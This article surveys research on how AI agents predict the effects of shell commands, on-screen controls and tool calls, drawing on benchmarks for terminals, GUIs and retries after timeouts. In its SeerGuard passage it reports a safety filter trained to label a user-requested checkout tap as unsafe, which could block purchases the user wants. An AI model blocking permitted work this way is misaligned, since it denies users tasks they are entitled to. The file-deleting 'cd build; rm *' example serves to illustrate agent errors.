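Predictions of what a command prints and of how it changes the state need separate scores. Many commands that change the state, such as `rm` and `find` with `-delete`, normally print nothing when they succeed, so a model that always answered "no output" would usually be right about their output even if it couldn't predict which files they affect. Scoring only the state has a similar problem, because `ls` and `cat` change nothing, and a model that always answered "no change" would be right about them even if it couldn't predict what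 they print.

### One message, two outcomes

Suppose a Bash shell is in a folder that holds only `notes.txt` and `draft.txt`, with no subfolder called `build`. The agent wants to empty `build`, so it combines `cd build`, which is meant to enter the subfolder, with `rm *`, which deletes the files in the current folder.

If a semicolon joins `cd` and `rm *`, Bash runs `rm *` even when `cd` fails. The shell is then still in its original directory, so `rm *` deletes both files there. With `&&`, Bash runs `rm *` only if `cd` succeeds, so a failed `cd` means that Bash deletes neither file.

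| Command | Message printed | Exit status | Files left |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cd build; rm *` | `cd: build: No such file or directory` | 0 | None |
| `cd build && rm *` | `cd: build: No such file or directory` | 1 | `notes.txt`, `draft.txt` |

When a command ends, it returns a number called the exit status, which is 0 for success. Bash returns the status of the last command it ran, which is the successful `rm` in the first row and the failed `cd` in the second. The exit status therefore indicates success for the harmful version and failure for the harmless one. A model could predict the printed output exactly in both cases and still be wrong about whether the files survive.

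To get the state right, the model has to track the working directory and whether `build` exists, which may depend on a command that failed many steps earlier. It also has to know how the commands work. Bash replaces `*` with file names just before running `rm`, so the names come from the shell's working directory at that point. By default, `*` leaves out hidden files, and `rm` does not delete directories.

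The chain of inferences can be much longer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model predicting the output of `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`, which fetches data from a local server and formats it. The model reasoned that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started and nothing was listening on port 3000. `curl` would fail without a message because of `-s`, and the formatter would receive empty input and report a parsing error. If the model had not accounted for the missing Node.js, it could easily have predicted formatted data instead.

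### Predictions for one fixed machine

Training or testing a predictor requires commands paired with their actual effects. In *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) collected 2.1 million such pairs for 86 Linux commands. They wanted to build better honeypots, which are decoy computers that imitate a real system without running an attacker's commands.

The commands came from three sources. The first was a program that chose arguments at random from a pool shared by all commands, so `find` could receive an option that only `df` has. The second was a program that followed a grammar for each command, based on its manual page, and so used only arguments that the command accepts. The third was NL2CMD, an existing collection of commands, adapted to the files on the test machine.

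Each command ran in a small virtual machine that returned to the same saved state afterwards. The system recorded the output, the error messages, the exit status and a "patch", which lists everything the command added, replaced, removed or moved. The patch covers files, the working directory, environment variables and several other settings. For `cd build; rm *` in the example, it would list two removals.

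Ragsdale and Boppana then trained CodeT5, a small model with 220 million parameters, on 500,000 examples from each source. They tested it on 357 commands from honeypot logs and scored output and state separately. The output score measures how closely the predicted text resembles the real text. If *P* is the set of predicted changes and *T* the set of real ones, the state score is

|*P* ∩ *T*| / |*P* ∪ *T*|

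A model that predicted the loss of `notes.txt` but not of `draft.txt` would score 1/2.

| Predictor | Exact match (%) | Output score (%) | State score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie, a honeypot with hand-written rules | 16.5 | 34.5 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.1 | 58.2 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24.7 | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| CodeT5 trained on NL2CMD | 24.1 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| CodeT5 trained on random arguments | 33.3 | 60.5 | 38.3 |
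| CodeT5 trained on grammar-based arguments | 45.7 | 73.5 | 57.8 |

The two GPT models are about 1 point apart on output and 41 points apart on state. Part of that gap may come from the notation, because the models had to write the changes in an unfamiliar compact format. But the CodeT5 models all trained on this format, and they show a similar pattern. Random arguments led to better output predictions but worse state predictions than NL2CMD. When the grammar-based training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 examples, exact matches rose from 35.3% to 45.7%, while the state score stayed at about 58%.

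Better training examples helped more with predicting the state. Ragsdale and Boppana reran each command with some of its arguments removed to see which ones mattered. In `uname -a -s -r`, for example, `-s` and `-r` add nothing because `-a` already prints everything they would. When they trained only on commands whose arguments mostly mattered, the state score rose to 63.1% and exact matches to 48.2%.

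Even an exact match can contain wrong numbers, because the scoring program replaces numbers with markers before comparing. This is sensible for process numbers and times, which nobody could predict, but it also means a model that predicts 14 lines for a file with 12 can still get full marks.

The comparison with the GPT models doesn't show that CodeT5 understands shells better, because CodeT5 had seen hundreds of thousands of commands run on the test machine, while the GPT models had only a written description of it. Every test also started from the same saved state. Ragsdale and Boppana acknowledge that a predictor for other systems would have to take the current state as an input and keep it up to date.

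### Predictions inside real agent sessions

Zuo and colleagues built AgentWorldBench to test whether models can predict the results of actions in longer sessions. It has 2,170 test cases from seven kinds of environment, including web services and on-screen controls. For the terminal part, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 worked on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line agents. The researchers took the first and last steps of each session and three in between, then kept a random half of these. For each remaining step, the model being tested receives the session so far and the next command, and has to write what the terminal showed.

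GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real output and grades its format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. It is strict about anything the session determines, such as the contents of a file that the agent wrote earlier. It accepts any plausible contents for a file that already existed and that the agent has never opened. This is fair because the predicting model has no access to those contents, but it means that a prediction can score well and still be a poor basis for deciding whether to delete the file.

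The benchmark doesn't score the state separately, so a mistake about it lowers the score only if it shows in the output. Zuo and colleagues therefore added programmatic checks. One set covers commands that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another covers steps whose output depends on an earlier change, such as reading a file after editing it.

| Model | Terminal score (0–100) | Failing commands (% correct) | Earlier changes (% correct) |
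|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.7 | 77.7 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 81.0 | 56.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 88.7 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5 | 77.0 | 50.0 |

The researchers trained their own model, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, for this kind of prediction. The terminal score is an average of grades, so 59.2 doesn't mean that 59.2% of the predictions were right. The score also depends on which model does the grading. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges the researchers tried, although all three ranked the predictors in nearly the same order. Across the whole benchmark, all three gave their lowest grades for factual accuracy and some of their highest for format.

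Every model did much better on failing commands than on earlier changes. Many failures have a cause that is easy to find in the session, such as a missing file, whereas an edit from many steps back may never have appeared on the screen. The results for failing commands may also overstate the models' ability, because every command in that set fails and a model that predicted failure too often would not be penalized.

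With web services, the same models kept track of earlier changes much better. GPT-5.4 got 88.0% of these cases right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 80.0%. This may be because a service often returns the record it has just changed, so the model can read the new state. After a successful `rm`, the model has to infer the new state from the command alone.

### Keeping a record of the state

If silent changes are the problem, recording them as they happen should help. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* with a system called Trace2Env. When an agent deletes `report.txt`, the terminal may print nothing, but a later `cat report.txt` must produce an error. For each command, the predicting model therefore proposes both the output and a list of changes to the state. The harness checks the list against a set of rules, saves it, and makes the updated state available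 at the next step.

The model can also consult a reference file, which GPT-5.6 Sol compiled from 20 recorded terminal sessions. The file describes the possible actions and the parts of the state worth tracking, and includes rules and examples of real output. The table gives scores on the terminal part of AgentWorldBench, with GPT-5.2 again as judge.

| Information available to the model | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
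|---|---|---|
| The session so far | 55.8 | 60.7 |
| The session and a saved state | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| The session and the reference file | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| The session, a saved state and the reference file | 65.4 | 64.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.3 points from the saved state alone, more than twice its lead over GPT-5.4 in the earlier results. DeepSeek gained only 1.4 points from the saved state, and did slightly better with the reference file alone than with both the file and the saved state.

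In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Sol, adding examples of real output to the reference file's basic description of actions and state raised the score by about 2.5 points. Adding general rules without examples didn't improve the score.

### From one prediction to a whole session

Before each prediction, AgentWorldBench gives the model the true session so far, so a mistake at one step can't affect the next. In a simulated session, each prediction builds on the ones before it, so mistakes can carry forward. *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats predicting a single step and simulating a sequence as two levels of ability. If errors are independent and a model is right at each step with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 20, that is 0.36. Some errors, though, would never affect a later step.

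Long and colleagues tested an agent on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game. The agent completed 93% of them in the real game and 97% in a simulation, where a language model generated the game's replies from a prompt. But when the researchers repeated the agent's simulated moves in the real game, only 3% of the tasks succeeded.

In one session, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with the command `put`, which the game doesn't support. The simulation reported that the box was in place, and its later output stayed consistent with that until the task was complete. In the real game, the agent would still have been carrying the box. Most ALFWorld tasks end with putting an object somewhere, so this mistake may explain much of the collapse. With Trace2Env as the simulator, the agent completed 88% of the tasks in simulation, and 85% succeeded in the real game.

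The researchers didn't run this experiment on a terminal, where the figures could be quite different. But the same thing could happen with `cd build; rm *`. A simulator that wrongly assumed `build` existed would show no error and an empty `build` folder. If every later reply agreed with that, someone who read only the transcript would find nothing wrong.

### Predictions that nobody asks for

In all these tests, someone asks the model for a prediction, but an agent at work has to decide for itself to make one. Zuo and colleagues looked for unprompted predictions in the written reasoning of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as it worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and compared them with what the terminal returned. The model was right in 69.9% of the steps where it made a prediction, and in 78.3% after it was trained to predict environments.

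One task shows how a prediction can change what an agent does. The agent had to set up the mail program Postfix so that messages to a mailing list reached another program. Before the training, it predicted that a routing rule would be enough, and it kept adjusting the routing until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that Postfix would reject the unknown address before checking any routing rule, so it added the address to the known recipients and passed the task.

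The percentages cover only the steps with a written prediction, so they don't show how often the agent thought ahead. Giving an agent a separate predictor may not be enough either. Zuo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qian and others in which agents could use a world model as a tool but failed to use it well for planning.

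## What on-screen controls and dialogs do

Computer-use agents work through a program's graphical interface instead of sending it commands. They click, drag and type, so every button, menu and switch is a tool for them. A button has no schema and usually no written description, so the agent has to work out what the button does from its label, icon and place on the screen.

### From a screenshot to a click

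At each step the harness sends the model a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. Programs provide the tree, a text outline of their interface, for screen readers. It lists each control's type and, if the developers supplied them, its name and current state. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out with the mouse or keyboard, and the next screenshot or tree shows the result.

A single model can do all of this, but many agents divide the work. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design with two models. The policy model writes an action in words, such as "click the red button", and the grounding model turns those words into coordinates, such as (731, 244). In the paper's version, the grounding model receives only the current screenshot and the action, so it can't detect whether the policy chose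 the wrong button.

An agent can fail by choosing the wrong control, even if it hits that control accurately, or by missing the right one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the phone agent AppAgent as an example of the second failure, which a small error in position can cause.

 

### Controls that are easy to find and hard to understand

*AutoGUI* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a magnifying-glass icon may open a search box or enlarge the page. If the icon has no label, the agent has to infer its function from the surrounding controls. The accessibility tree would identify the function only if the developers gave the icon a name.

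A switch is harder to predict because the effect of a click depends on the switch's current position, and a second click undoes the first. The label can also be ambiguous, since "Mute" may mean that the sound is off or that a click will turn it off.

A dialog button can do the opposite of what its label suggests. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a subscription, and the website shows a dialog that reads "Cancel your subscription?" with two buttons, "Cancel" and "Continue". "Cancel" closes the dialog and keeps the subscription. An agent that matches the user's word to the label will click the wrong button, and the dialog will disappear as if the request had succeeded. The accessibility tree doesn't help, because it also names the button "Cancel".

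### Tests of function

To find out what controls do, Li and colleagues had a program operate them on websites and Android phones. The program recorded the accessibility tree before and after each action, and a language model inferred the control's function from the difference. If a column of new buttons appeared, for example, the control probably opened a menu. In a small check, 96.7% of the descriptions that remained after filtering were correct, compared with 95.5% for a trained human annotator. These figures measure the quality of the descriptions, not how well people do on the test built from them.

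In that test, a model has to locate a control from a description of its function. General-purpose models of the time scored between 3.0% and 7.8%. A low score could mean that a model didn't understand the description or that it couldn't give accurate coordinates for anything.

*AutoGUI-v2* (2026) tests whether models can find the same kinds of screen region from a description of their appearance and from a description of their function, as in "Which region should you interact to switch workspaces?" The difference between the two scores indicates how much of the difficulty comes from function.

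| Model | Found from appearance (%) | Found from function (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 93.7 | 84.6 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.3 | 84.4 | 7.9 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 88.5 | 64.7 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 36.7 | 31.4 | 5.3 |

GPT-5 missed almost two-thirds of the regions even with a description of their appearance, so most of its errors were probably in locating them. UGround, a model built for locating controls, did much worse when the question mentioned only a region's function.

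Other questions require the model to predict what a highlighted control will do. Models often chose wrong answers that described the effects of similar-looking controls on the same screen. Commercial models did better than open ones on these questions, although the open ones were better at locating regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strong results call for some caution because the same model wrote the descriptions the answers were based on. People checked them, but nobody clicked the controls to establish the correct answers.

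*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) marks the relevant control on the screenshot so that models don't have to locate it. Its 3,483 questions cover 292 applications on six platforms. In some, the model identifies a control's function or current state. In others, it picks the screenshot that would follow a given action, or judges from a series of screenshots whether the task is complete. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

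| Model | Function of a control | Current state | Effect of an action | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 84.1 | 78.9 | 71.6 | 69.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.8 | 53.2 | 51.7 | 16.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 22.2 | 38.7 |

Most of the models were better at naming a control's function than at predicting the effect of using it. In one question about the Safari browser, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered that a "What's New" panel blocked the icons around it, but the icons were still usable. Gemini's explanation was that standard design disables everything behind such a window. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the main results include no human scores for comparison.

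UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training for computer use. It was better than the original at judging whether a task was complete, but much worse at predicting effects. Shi and colleagues suspect that the extra training made it less able to follow the format of the questions, so the drop may not reflect a loss of knowledge.

### Switches that are already in the right position

Switches can be used to test whether an agent takes the current state into account. In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots of 40,918 switches and checkboxes from phone interfaces and wrote two instructions for each, one to turn the setting on and one to turn it off. The agent should click only when the setting isn't already in the requested state.

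Most agents got fewer than half of the cases right, and the best, Qwen2-VL-72B, got 66.4%. An agent that always clicked the switch accurately, without checking its position, would get 50%. The agents did tend to click the switch regardless of its position. Prompting them to check the state first made little difference, but training them to compare the current state with the desired one raised accuracy by more than 30%.

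The scores also measure the decision to click separately from the accuracy of the click. When a click was needed, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided to click almost every time, but hit the right place only about 20% of the time. This inaccuracy sometimes prevented unwanted changes, because a needless click that misses the switch leaves the setting unchanged. With a better grounding model, which locates controls on the screen, some of those needless clicks would change settings.

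Two models produced the labels and had to agree on them. In a manual check of 200, 91% of the states were correct, so even a perfect agent would score below 100%.

### Misclicks and misunderstandings in whole tasks

An agent can fail a task because it misunderstands a control or because it uses the mouse in the wrong place. Shi and colleagues give examples of both from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop programs. In one task, UI-TARS had to turn text separated by commas into a table. It found the right dialog but accepted the default separator, a tab, reasoning that it "perfectly matches our need to separate by commas". In a spreadsheet task, an agent knew that dragging the small square at the corner of a cell copies its formula, but it dragged between the wrong coordinates.

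Shi and colleagues turned 39 of their questions into small tasks to see how knowledge relates to success. One question asked whether a browser restricted search results to Japan, and the matching task was to turn that restriction on. The five models tested never completed a task after answering its question incorrectly. After a correct answer, they completed between 0 and 20%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is necessary but not sufficient, and attribute many of the remaining failures to imprecise clicking. The evidence that it is necessary is weak, though, because two of the models completed no tasks and the others succeeded so rarely that a few wrong answers without a success could easily be chance.

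*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, sorts mistakes in longer tasks into categories. In a grounding failure, the agent had the right target but its click or drag landed elsewhere. In a scope error, it worked on the wrong records, objects or period, for example by changing a whole column instead of the selected rows. More accurate clicks and drags would prevent grounding failures but not scope errors. The hardest tasks required agents to keep track of state over many steps or combine information from several sources.

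Even rare mistakes add up in long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that its tasks take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld. An agent can often correct a harmless misclick by trying again, but a misunderstood setting may go unnoticed until the end of the task.

### Predicting the next screen

An agent that doesn't know what a button does could use a world model to predict the result before clicking. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, built one for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Most of the screen stays the same after a typical click, so their system first predicts the change in words and then draws it:

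Δ = *f*ₜₑₓₜ(*s*, *a*)

*s*′ = *f*ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ(*s*, Δ)

Here *s* is the current screenshot, *a* the proposed action, Δ a description of the change and *s*′ the predicted screenshot. A vision-language model writes the description, for example that a menu has opened, and an image-editing model alters the current screenshot to match it. Both models were trained on recorded Office sessions, for which GPT-5 had described the difference between the screens before and after each action. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the vision-language model for accurate descriptions of a suitable length.

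Before acting, the agent proposes several actions, receives a predicted screen for each and chooses one. In one example, the agent had to password-protect an Excel workbook. It received predicted screens for clicking each of several controls and chose "Protect Workbook". The table shows task scores out of 100 with different kinds of prediction.

| Agent's model | No prediction | Text | Image | Image and text |
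|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 41.0 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 46.3 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 36.5 |

Images helped all four agents slightly. The reported relative gains of 8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 4% for GPT-4o amount to 2.9 and 1.6 points. Every agent did worse with both text and image than with the image alone. Guan and colleagues suggest that the text and image predictions sometimes contradicted each other, or that their errors added up.

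They also conclude that structural information matters more than visual fidelity. An agent needs to know that a menu will open, but not exactly how its icons will look. As evidence, they report that agents did better with their system than with GPT-Image-1.5, a general image generator that they say produces more faithful pictures. But their published comparison of image quality covers four set-ups, none of which uses GPT-Image-1.5. The other results don't clearly support the conclusion either. The text predictions describe the structural change without visual detail, yet all four agents did better with images.

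A predicted screen may look sharp and realistic but leave out the effect of the action, so visual fidelity is not a reliable sign of a good prediction. In a study of phone agents, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to draw the next screen sometimes return something close to the current one, even when the real screen changes a great deal. This happened more often when the change was larger, and the agents also succeeded less often in those cases.

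One method predicts a compact numerical representation of the next screen instead of drawing it. Training pushes that prediction away from the representation of the current screen. The method improved success by up to 40.6%, in relative terms, over models that draw screens. Some of that gain may come from the same training also showing the model the correct action at each step.

For safety checks, a sentence describing what a tap will do may be enough. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts the consequence of a tap in words and blocks the tap if it seems dangerous. Together with a filter for harmful requests, the system raised one agent's combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596. But one of its training examples labels a tap on "checkout" as unsafe, although the user had asked the agent to buy a T-shirt. A system that learns from such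 examples could block purchases that the user wants.

### Foresight compared with a tutorial

An agent that already knows which button protects a workbook has less need to predict what the other buttons would do. In a preprint, Nguyen and colleagues tested this by giving agents a tutorial for each task, with and without predictions. They used 360 tasks from OSWorld and 169 scientific-software tasks from the ScienceBoard benchmark. People had found and tested web tutorials for 110 of the OSWorld tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the rest of the tutorials after searching the web, using the task request and the first screenshot.

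At each step, the policy proposed three actions and a second call to the same model, the judge, chose one. In some runs, the judge also received text predictions of each action's outcome. In others, it received screenshots of the actual outcomes, which the harness collected by saving the virtual machine, trying each action and restoring the machine. Apart from rare random differences, such as a changed advertisement, these screenshots were as accurate as any visual world model's predictions could be.

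The table shows the percentage of OSWorld tasks that Qwen3-VL-32B completed within 15 or 50 steps. The predictions and screenshots look two steps ahead.

| Tutorial | Information about the future | 15 steps (%) | 50 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 43.8 | 47.4 |
| No | Text predictions | 44.9 | 49.4 |
| No | Real screenshots | 48.0 | 50.6 |
| Yes | None | 51.7 | 57.4 |
| Yes | Text predictions | 50.1 | 51.5 |
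| Yes | Real screenshots | 51.6 | 57.7 |

Real screenshots of future states added 4.2 points at 15 steps and 3.2 at 50 when the model had no tutorial, but made almost no difference when it had one. The tutorial alone added 7.9 points at 15 steps and 10.0 at 50. On ScienceBoard, whose programs the models probably knew less well, a tutorial raised the same model's success rate from 18.3% to 40.2%.

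This result is consistent with the small gains that Guan and colleagues found, since their experiment gave agents predictions but no tutorials. Both results suggest that predictions can partly make up for not knowing an application. Lack of application knowledge appears to be the larger problem in these tasks, and using a tutorial also takes much less computation than simulating several possible outcomes at every step.

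The comparison is not entirely even, however, because both the policy and the judge received the tutorial, while only the judge saw the real screenshots of what each proposed action led to. Those screenshots can't help if all three proposed actions are wrong. When only the judge received the tutorial, success rose by just 1.4 points at 15 steps and 0.5 at 50, less than with the screenshots. The tutorial therefore seems to help mainly by improving the actions the policy proposes.

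A tutorial also lists the steps of the task in order, and Gemini, a stronger model, wrote most of the tutorials for the exact request. Some of the gain may therefore come from Gemini's planning rather than from facts about controls. But the tutorials from the web, which covered 110 tasks, were about as useful as Gemini's. Within 50 steps, the agent completed 74.5% of the tasks with the web tutorials and 75.0% with Gemini's.

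Foresight did help on some tasks where the tutorial was partly right but missed steps. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 such tasks, which the agent completed only with the real screenshots. Seeing an action's result in advance helped when the action had an obvious visible effect, such as creating a file, or when the agent had too few steps to try the alternatives.

Nguyen and colleagues also had Gemini classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen real future screenshots. Most often, the agent misjudged whether the task was complete, which sometimes made it stop too early. The next most common problem was that the judge didn't recognise which action would make progress, and often repeated one that had already failed. All the agents used Qwen models that weren't specially trained to judge predicted screens, so a model with that training might make better use of the same screenshots.

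## Reading results, errors and uncertain outcomes

A computer-use agent gets a new screenshot after every click, but an agent that calls functions or web services usually learns what a call did only from the text that comes back. In the notation of the first section, it sees *r* and has to infer *s*′. The text may leave out something important, and sometimes no text comes back.

### What a timeout can mean

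A timeout means the harness stopped waiting for a reply. Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $49, and the call times out. The request may never have arrived, in which case the customer hasn't been charged. The service may have charged the customer, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the charge will go through a minute or an hour later.

The agent can check the list of charges, but an empty list doesn't prove that the charge failed. The charge may not have gone through yet, or the list may take a few minutes to update. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) works out how often the action happens in each case, depending on what the agent does next.

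| Next step | Request never ran | Request still on its way | Request ran, but the list doesn't show it yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Once | Once | Once |
| Retry with no key or a different one | Once | Twice | Twice |
| Don't retry | Never | Once | Once |

The key in the first row is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a retry is justified only if such a key protects it, or if the evidence shows that the first request has not taken effect and will not do so later. An agent that retries without either may, by luck, charge the customer only once, and it would then get full marks on a benchmark that compares only final states.

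### Twelve faults in six services

In the September preprint *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how agents deal with such failures. The test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In a typical task, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary. Every task ends with an instruction to do each action exactly once.

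LIMBO injects twelve types of fault. Four are timeouts, in which the request never runs, runs but the reply is lost, runs 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or runs after a random delay of up to two hours. The agent gets the same timeout message whether or not the action has happened. Two more are general server errors, one where the action completed and one where it didn't. The others are an interrupted batch, a request that the network delivers twice, and four plain failures, such as a rate limit. A hidden ledger records every effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

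Li ran nine models in a simple loop and also ran some of them in three production harnesses, Codex CLI, Hermes and GitHub Copilot CLI. The study covers 25,930 episodes in total. The table shows how often each model duplicated an action in the simple loop. The second column combines missing replies, server errors that hid a completed action, and interrupted batches.

| Model | A check would reveal the effect (%) | Request still on its way (%) | Request delivered twice (%) |
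|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |

(GPT-4.1, the ninth model, did worse in every column but completed only 87% of the planned episodes.)

Li counts the first six as frontier models. When a reply went missing after a timeout, these models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before trying again. They duplicated it in 56% of episodes when the request was still on its way and in 74% when the network delivered the request twice. The estimates for single models are rough. GPT-6 Astra's 25%, for example, has a 95% interval of 13 to 42%.

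The harness made little difference to the duplicate rate, which was between 35 and 37% with GPT-5.6 Sol in all three production harnesses and the simple loop.

The instruction to act exactly once reduced duplicates. When Li removed it for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, mostly because the weaker models became less careful. Duplicates on late requests rose from 58% to 71%. Users rarely add such an instruction, so the rates in everyday use could be higher than those in the table.

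### Why checking is not enough

Li proves that no policy based only on checking can be safe if a request may arrive late. Li considers an action that isn't idempotent, on a service that doesn't accept idempotency keys. The call times out at time 0, and the request is either lost for good or will run after a delay δ.

1. Take any policy that completes the task in the first world, and let *T* be the longest it needs. The original request never runs in that world, so the policy must send a second one by time *T*.
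2. Now let δ be longer than *T*. In the second world, the original request hasn't changed anything by time *T*, so every check up to then gives the same answer as in the first world.
3. The policy depends only on what the agent observes. Since the observations are the same, it sends a second request in the second world too.
4. The original request then runs after all, and the action has happened twice.

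A policy with a larger *T* waits longer before retrying, but a delay longer than *T* can still cause a duplicate. A policy that never retries can't cause a duplicate here, but it leaves the task undone whenever the request is lost rather than delayed.

Waiting works if the service guarantees that no request runs later than some time Δ after the agent sent it, but few services publish such a limit. If changes take up to λ to show in the list, the agent can wait Δ + λ and then check it. When every late request ran after 90 seconds, a harness that assumed a limit of 120 seconds got 99% of the episodes right. With random delays of up to two hours, assuming a limit of one hour got 84% right, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes.

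Agents that chose to wait after a timeout could still mistake a delayed post for a failed one. One of LIMBO's social platforms takes up to three minutes to list a new post, a delay stated in the tool's description. A post that goes live 90 seconds after the agent sends it may therefore not show up until 270 seconds after sending, so an agent that waits three minutes after a timeout and then checks can still find nothing. In all 123 late-request episodes in which the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, it produced a duplicate.

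### How an idempotency key solves it

With a key, the request could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "billing_create_charge",
  "arguments": {
    "customer": "C-17",
    "amount_cents": 4900,
    "idempotency_key": "invoice-2041"
  }
}
```

The service carries out the first request it receives with the key `invoice-2041` and stores the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome without making another charge. This makes the call idempotent, so the agent can repeat the request until it gets a reply. The charge then happens exactly once, because a reply means that the service has processed the request, and every copy carries the same key, including one that arrives late or twice.

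In LIMBO's standard version, only the billing service and one social platform accept keys. Li also ran four models in a version where every action that wasn't already idempotent accepted one. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% overall, from 61% to 9% on late requests, and from 74% to 7% on double deliveries. The agents' only instruction to use the keys was a sentence in each tool's description, but they attached one in 98% of episodes with a fault.

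The remaining duplicates came from agents that didn't use the keys consistently. On late requests, none of the 432 retries with the original key produced a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt without a key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both times the action happened twice.

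Liu and colleagues found that a small change in wording can lead a model to use the wrong key. They gave three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra) the original key, the service's rules and an extra, invalid key. When the prompt called the extra key an "Alternative key string", Luna retried with the original key in 39 of 40 cases. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the original key in only 10 cases and used the invalid one in 11. Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test covers only four tasks, with the models' reasoning turned off.

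Services also don't keep keys forever. Under RetryBench's rules, the service stores a key for 24 hours, and a retry with the same key after that is unprotected.

A harness can create the keys itself. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) calculate each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. All retries within one call share a key, but if the agent makes the call again much later, the key changes because the time has changed. Their harness also checks for the intended effect before it retries. Li tested a similar check without keys, and it hardly helped strong models, which already check by themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 acted exactly once in 77% of episodes with or without the check.

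Automatic retries are harmful without idempotency keys. Many client libraries repeat a failed request before any error reaches the model. When Li added this behaviour, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

Preventing a duplicate also doesn't establish whether the original action took place. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed a test harness after a service had carried out an action but before the harness had recorded it. With idempotency keys but no procedure for checking with the service what had happened, the harness reported unfinished actions as ambiguous instead of resending them. It caused no duplicates but left all 100 cases unresolved.

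### Misunderstanding a tool and lacking information

An agent that charges a customer twice after a missing reply has made an avoidable mistake. It could have found the first charge in the list of charges, but it either didn't look or didn't realise that a request can succeed even if it times out. For faults of this type, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis could explain.

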